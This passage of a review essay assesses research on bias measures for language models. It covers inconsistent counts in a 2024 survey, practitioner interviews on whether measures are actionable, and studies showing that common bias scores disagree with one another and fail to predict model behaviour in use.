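The two yes-or-no answers might explain the gap if 59 papers mention reliability and 28 of them assess it properly. This would fit the group's later remark that very few papers "formally assess" reliability, but not the sentence that gives the figure of 28, which counts even implicit discussion. Either way, most papers ignore reliability, 81% if the correct count is 28 and 59% if it is 59. The phrase "only a very small number" is fair for 28 papers that assess reliability but too strong for 59 that discuss it.

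Other fields of evaluation also neglect reliability. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That criterion is narrower than "any aspect of reliability", so one can't rank the two literatures.

Delobelle and colleagues emphasize that only 42% (8 of 19) of the papers that complain about unreliable measures study the reliability of their own. But the table shows nearly the same rate, 41% (51 of 124), among all the other papers, so those that complain are no worse than the rest, though one would hope they'd be better. The gap is larger between papers that have a clear motivation for their measure, where the rate is 47%, and papers that don't, where it is 21% (7 of 33).

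The number of papers reviewed is uncertain, given as 143 in the table, 146 in the text and 149 in the appendix. The share without a clear motivation is 20% in the text and 23% in the table and appendix. Adding or removing three papers can change a percentage by only about two points, so a fifth to a quarter of the papers still lack a clear motivation, and nearly half still mention no intended use.

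The remaining discrepancies are harmless:

- **The cut-off date.** It is April 2024 in the description of the search and June 2024 in the section on limitations. The appendix contains no paper dated 2024, so in practice the sample ends with 2023.
- **The added papers.** The text has five papers from earlier surveys and the flow diagram has four. The total of 1,181 works with four, added to the 1,177 English-language papers from the Anthology.
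- **The excluded papers.** In the diagram, 193 papers drop out because the group could not retrieve them, and then 193 drop out of the remaining 142 for not introducing a metric. The second step is impossible, and someone probably entered the same group twice. Removing 193 once from 335 leaves 142, and the four additions bring the total to 146.

### What the design leaves open

Delobelle and colleagues acknowledge that they miss important work from machine learning venues by concentrating on the ACL community. They say they chose this scope to learn how NLP researchers discuss bias measures and whether their papers give enough information to act on. The scope is reasonable for that purpose, but it does not justify applying the percentages to bias research as a whole. Bean and colleagues, however, included the main machine learning conferences and found a similar share of papers that define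 what they measure (78.2%).

The search terms narrow the sample further, because they would miss a paper whose abstract mentions "measuring" bias or a "benchmark" but doesn't include "metric" or any form of "evaluate".

Most of the measures in the sample also predate today's chatbots, and a measure's reliability can change with the models it is applied to. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) rebuilt ten published bias tools and ran them on ten frontier models. Only two tools reached even moderate reliability, though the tools it also ran on weaker models were more reliable there. The study worked from the published designs rather than the original code, and its estimates have wide margins of error, so it doesn't settle how reliable any single tool is. But if the result holds, a 2020 paper could have reported its measure's reliability accurately and still mislead someone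 who uses that measure to test a model today.

A more serious limit is that the review codes only what the papers say. Creators may explain a measure's use elsewhere, such as in the documentation of its code. Ghosh and Wilson looked briefly at such documentation for some of their papers and found mostly instructions for running the files, so the missing information is probably not there either. For a measure closer to action, they also counted the papers that recommend how to put their findings into practice in real systems, and found only 20 of 189.

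Neither review examined whether using a measure led anyone to make better or worse decisions. CrowS-Pairs, one of the best-known bias measures, is on the list of papers with an unclear motivation or none, but people evidently adopted it anyway. They may have used it badly because they lacked guidance, or they may have worked out for themselves what it was good for. Finding out would require asking practitioners.

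The group also did not record who each measure was meant for, though they could have noted whether authors mention developers, regulators or the people a system affects. The advice to consider the audience may be sound, but the review did not measure how often researchers already follow it.

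## Do later studies of evaluation in practice support the diagnosis?

Delobelle and colleagues argue that people often can't act on the results of bias measures, partly because the creators of those measures leave out information. Later interviews support the first claim well but the second only partly, because many practitioners reject public measures that don't fit their product, and others see a bad result but work for a company with no plan for dealing with it.

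### Twelve people who measure representational harms

The closest test of the diagnosis is *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. In the summer of 2024, Emma Harvey and six colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who worked on search engines, chatbots and content moderation tools. Half were at big technology companies. The practitioners described how they measured representational harms, and the interviewers asked about seven desirable properties of a measure: validity, reliability, specificity (whether it suits the system and its setting), extensibility (whether it can be adapted), scalability, interpretability and actionability.

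All 12 had rejected at least one public measure because it lacked one of these properties, and five could not use any public measure. They knew of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, among others, but no measure had more than two users among the 12.

They considered validity and specificity first, and most thought about interpretability and actionability only once a measure had passed on those two. Six people had concerns about actionability, some because they doubted the measure was valid or couldn't interpret its results. This fits the view that actionability depends heavily on validity, but the five desiderata don't require creators to demonstrate that a measure is valid.

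Better reporting could fix some of the complaints. Seven interviewees said that measures lacked a clear definition of what they were meant to capture, or a link between that concept and existing theory. Another complaint was that tests produce a number with no indication of when it becomes a problem. Harvey and colleagues suggest that creators publish the scores their measure gives on known datasets and explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8. The engineers with their 0.3 would then have something to compare it with, though they would still have to decide what level of harm to accept.

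Reporting would do less to address the other complaints. One interviewee looked through a dataset meant to test hate-speech detectors for gender bias and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Half the interviewees were uncomfortable using public benchmarks at all, because a model may have seen the test items in training. A clear statement of intended use would help a team reject an unsuitable measure sooner, but the team would still need a suitable one. Many interviewees had built their own from company data.

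### Reliability, and the harms nobody measures

None of the interviewees reported rejecting a measure because it was unreliable. This doesn't support the 2024 paper's expectation that doubts about reliability stop people from acting. Harvey and colleagues suspect that the interviewees never considered reliability because they had already rejected the measures on other grounds.

Another possible explanation is that practitioners lack reliability figures. Most papers in the 2024 review don't discuss reliability, and practitioners can hardly reject a measure over a margin of error that nobody has published. If this explanation is right, publishing the figures could change decisions now, whereas on Harvey and colleagues' account reliability would start to matter once measures become more valid and specific. The interviews can't show which explanation is correct.

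Five interviewees said they gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the same interviews, adds that colleagues and managers would not value such measurements. Giving these harms low priority is understandable when time is short, but it is the most worrying finding in the study. A company that measures only the harms it can reduce will not learn about the others, which may be the best reasons not to launch a product.

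The 2024 definition of actionability avoids this problem, at least in principle, because it counts a decision not to deploy as an action. A measure of harm can therefore be actionable even when the harm has no technical fix. The practitioners seem to have used "actionable" more narrowly, to mean that engineers could fix the fault.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 practitioners and got one interview. The other 11 came through professional networks, social media and referrals. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. Harvey and colleagues think the sample probably leans towards people who had trouble with public measures, so a result that holds for all 12 is weak evidence of how common the trouble is. They stopped when several interviews in a row had produced no new kinds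 of challenge, which is a reasonable way to list problems but not to count how many people have them.

The counts also depend on how the data were coded. The earlier report counts 11 of the 12 as raising validity and 11 as raising specificity, while the later one counts all of them as considering both. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

The study is also not fully independent of the 2024 paper, because Su Lin Blodgett co-wrote both. Harvey's co-authors drew up the seven properties from their own experience of measuring harms, and the interviewers raised any property that an interviewee had not mentioned. That actionability is on the list is therefore weak evidence that practitioners would have named it unprompted. The practitioners' ranking of it behind validity and specificity is better evidence of their views, because the list did not imply any order.

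### Results that lead nowhere

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shares no authors with the 2024 paper. Between February and May 2025, the researchers interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, for uses such as medical records, legal research and teaching. The interviews covered evaluation in general, not bias specifically. For 17 of the 19, the researchers found what they call a "results-actionability gap", meaning that a team collects evaluation data but can't turn it into improvements.

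They identify two causes. One is that results are often ambiguous. One team, for example, asked a young Black woman to try its chatbot, and she found it patronising. The team took this seriously but could not tell whether to change the tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the course of the conversation.

The other cause is that even a precise result may not show which part of a product is responsible. A typical product combines a model with written instructions, a document retrieval system and various settings, and one or several of these may be at fault. One interviewee said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve on if you don't know what caused it.

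Better reporting could remove some of the ambiguity. Several practitioners did not know what counted as a good score, and one was unsure whether 40% was good or bad. It would help them if a measure's creator justified an ideal value and described how systems behave above and below it. For the chatbot, a measure with a clear construct might at least separate condescending wording from oversimplified content.

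But the creator of a public measure can't tell which part of another team's product is at fault, so that team has to find out by experiment. Van der Maden and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. They also advise writing down, before building each component, how it is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. They base this advice on what the more successful teams said they did, and did not test whether it would help other teams.

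The figure of 17 in 19 also needs careful interpretation, because the gap concerns product improvements, whereas actionability in the 2024 sense includes other decisions. For example, a score of 4.6 can be a good reason to postpone a launch even if nobody knows its cause.

In practice, companies may not postpone a release when an evaluation finds a problem. One interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well the documents a chatbot retrieves support its answers. The best reply was that the team would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another interviewee described evaluators who report a problem late in development and are told that the product is going live and someone will deal with it later.

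The 2024 paper's remedy can achieve only so much, because the creators of a measure could explain exactly what a score of 0.5 means for users, but only the company can decide in advance what it will do at that score. Harvey and colleagues found similar obstacles. Some interviewees could not send customer data to outside tools, others could not use a dataset because of its licence, and some had no time to look for existing measures. One company wanted a few dozen test cases that must never fail, and it was unclear how to get those from a large benchmark. Four people said they had little incentive to measure representational harms at all.

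The teams that would need the extra information may not use public measures. Van der Maden and colleagues found that some interviewees looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on a finished product. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

### Does a good score predict good behaviour?

These practitioners' doubts about validity would matter less if common bias measures predicted how models behave in use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this for gender and occupation. Their standard test gives a model the words "accountant is", or the same with another of 40 occupations, and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. They summarise the results in three ways:

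- **Skew** is the average of the male probability minus the female one, much like the "He" minus "She" test described at the start.
- **Neutrality** is the average size of that difference, whichever gender it favours.
- **Stereotype** is the average lead of the stereotypical gender over the other one.

If a model leans 30 points towards men for "doctor" and 30 points towards women for "nurse", the leanings cancel out and its skew is 0, but the other two scores are both 30.

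For comparison, they asked the models for longer texts: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short paragraphs for people learning English. They generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task, classified each text by the gender of most of its pronouns, and calculated the same three scores. The table shows the rank correlations between the standard test and the longer texts. A value of 1 means that both rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite.

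| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12, and none of the nine is statistically significant. They also used the standard test to pick the least biased of three sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Its choice matched the one based on the longer texts in three of nine comparisons, the number expected from picking at random.

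These correlations are uncertain because they rest on only seven of the study's nine models. The standard test needs probabilities that were not available for the other two. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The skew correlations of 0.57 and 0.54 might be real, but a team choosing a model needs to know that the relationship holds for its own use, and these results don't show that.

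Scores on the longer tasks were also barely related to one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write lopsided user profiles. If so, no single score could predict bias in all these uses, which is a strong reason to ask the creators of a measure to state its intended use. Lum and colleagues have not validated their own tasks as realistic, and they warn that a language teacher should not choose a model based on the English exercises alone.

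A team concerned about bias in generated stories can test the stories directly. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compares the children's stories that models write for a daughter and for a son, keeping the model, the narrator's role and the cultural setting fixed. It also states the ideal that changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the roles and activities in the story when nobody has mentioned the child's interests. From this, a publisher can see who would lose out and how, which is much harder to see from the probability a model assigns to "his" after "accountant is".

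### Three methods, three rankings

Measures can also disagree when they are meant to capture similar kinds of bias. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five language models for gender bias and for nationality bias, using three methods:

- **Question answering.** The models answered questions from BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, and a higher share of correct answers counted as less bias.
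- **A model as judge.** The models answered loaded questions such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and another language model rated the answers for bias.
- **Sentiment.** The models responded to prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned, and a classifier compared how positive the responses were.

On nationality, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models ranked last in question answering, second with the judge and third on sentiment. On gender, Google's Flan-T5-XL ranked first with the judge and last on sentiment.

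One BBQ item shows how this can happen. A speaker says that one of two friends, the British one, was rude to all the guests at an event, and the question is "Who is a rude guest?" The Llama model's answer was that the question was not answerable. Under BBQ's scoring this is wrong, and the error counts towards bias. The answer could equally be called caution, since someone who was rude once may not be a rude person. Some of the judge's verdicts were also odd. When the question was why men are obsessed with sports, the judge passed Flan-T5-XL's answer, "They are competitive", as unbiased but failed a longer answer about history, culture and psychology.

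These rankings call for some caution. Berrayana and colleagues report no margins of error, so some of the differences in rank may be noise. They set out to compare the methods under identical conditions, but used thousands of BBQ questions and only 300 to 350 prompts for each of the other methods. The judge was also one of the five models being ranked. Their formula for the judge's score gives the share of *biased* answers, although they treat a high score as good. They may have reversed the score before ranking the models, but they don't say so.

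The examples are still enough to show that each method rewards something besides fairness, such as committing to an answer. Berrayana and colleagues recommend comparing models by rank and giving less weight to absolute scores. This would help a company choose a model from a catalogue, provided it knows which method's ranking to trust. But a ranking can't show whether the best model is good enough to use, because one of the five models always comes first, however biased they all are. Deciding that requires a score with a justified ideal value and some known link to harm, as Delobelle and colleagues proposed.

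### A statistical account of actionability

Fan and Wang present a procedure for deciding whether a gap between groups justifies intervening. They compare the gap to a raised marker in a blood test, which a doctor weighs against the test's precision and the costs of treating or waiting. In their simulations, the procedure had a 19.2% lower average decision cost than a rule based only on the size of the gap, and it produced fewer false alarms and missed biases.

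For real audits, they check how stable the recommendations are by keeping the trained model fixed, resampling the evaluation data many times and seeing how often the recommendation stays the same. They caution that a stable recommendation need not be morally or legally right; a measure of the wrong thing could produce very stable recommendations.

Delobelle and colleagues apply the term "actionable" to a measure together with what its creators have said about it, while Fan and Wang apply it to the evidence from one audit. In Fan and Wang's sense, the same measure could justify action in a large audit but not in a small one. Their procedure would be a useful addition to the reliability requirement, because a team can't decide what to do next from a margin of error alone. But the procedure depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much uncertainty an institution will tolerate. The company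 that runs the system would presumably set most of these values, and the people the system affects might set them very differently.

Delobelle and colleagues also write that some teams retrain models in response to what is mostly noise, but it is unclear how often this happens. None of the 12 people in Harvey's study reported rejecting a measure as unreliable, which could mean that noise rarely misleads them or that they don't notice when it does.

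### How other researchers use the concept

Of these later studies, only the one by Harvey and colleagues directly uses the 2024 paper. They cite it for the finding that measures often fail to support informed action, ask practitioners about actionability, and present their own advice on interpreting scores as a complement to the paper's recommendations. Their definition of actionability requires only that people can act on the measurements, not that the action be informed. They partly cover that second condition by listing validity and interpretability separately.

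van der Maden and colleagues cite neither the 2024 paper nor Harvey's study, and they describe the gap between results and action as previously undocumented. That is too strong, since Harvey's interviewees had already described much the same difficulty. On the other hand, they seem to have reached the idea on their own, which makes it more likely that the problem is real and not just a product of how one group of researchers thinks about bias.

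Berrayana and colleagues don't cite the 2024 paper either, and Lum and colleagues cite only Delobelle's earlier experiment on sentence templates. Fan and Wang don't mention the 2024 paper in their discussion of related work, so their use of the word "actionability" isn't evidence that it influenced them. None of these researchers checked a new measure against the five desiderata or tested whether giving practitioners the missing information would change their decisions.
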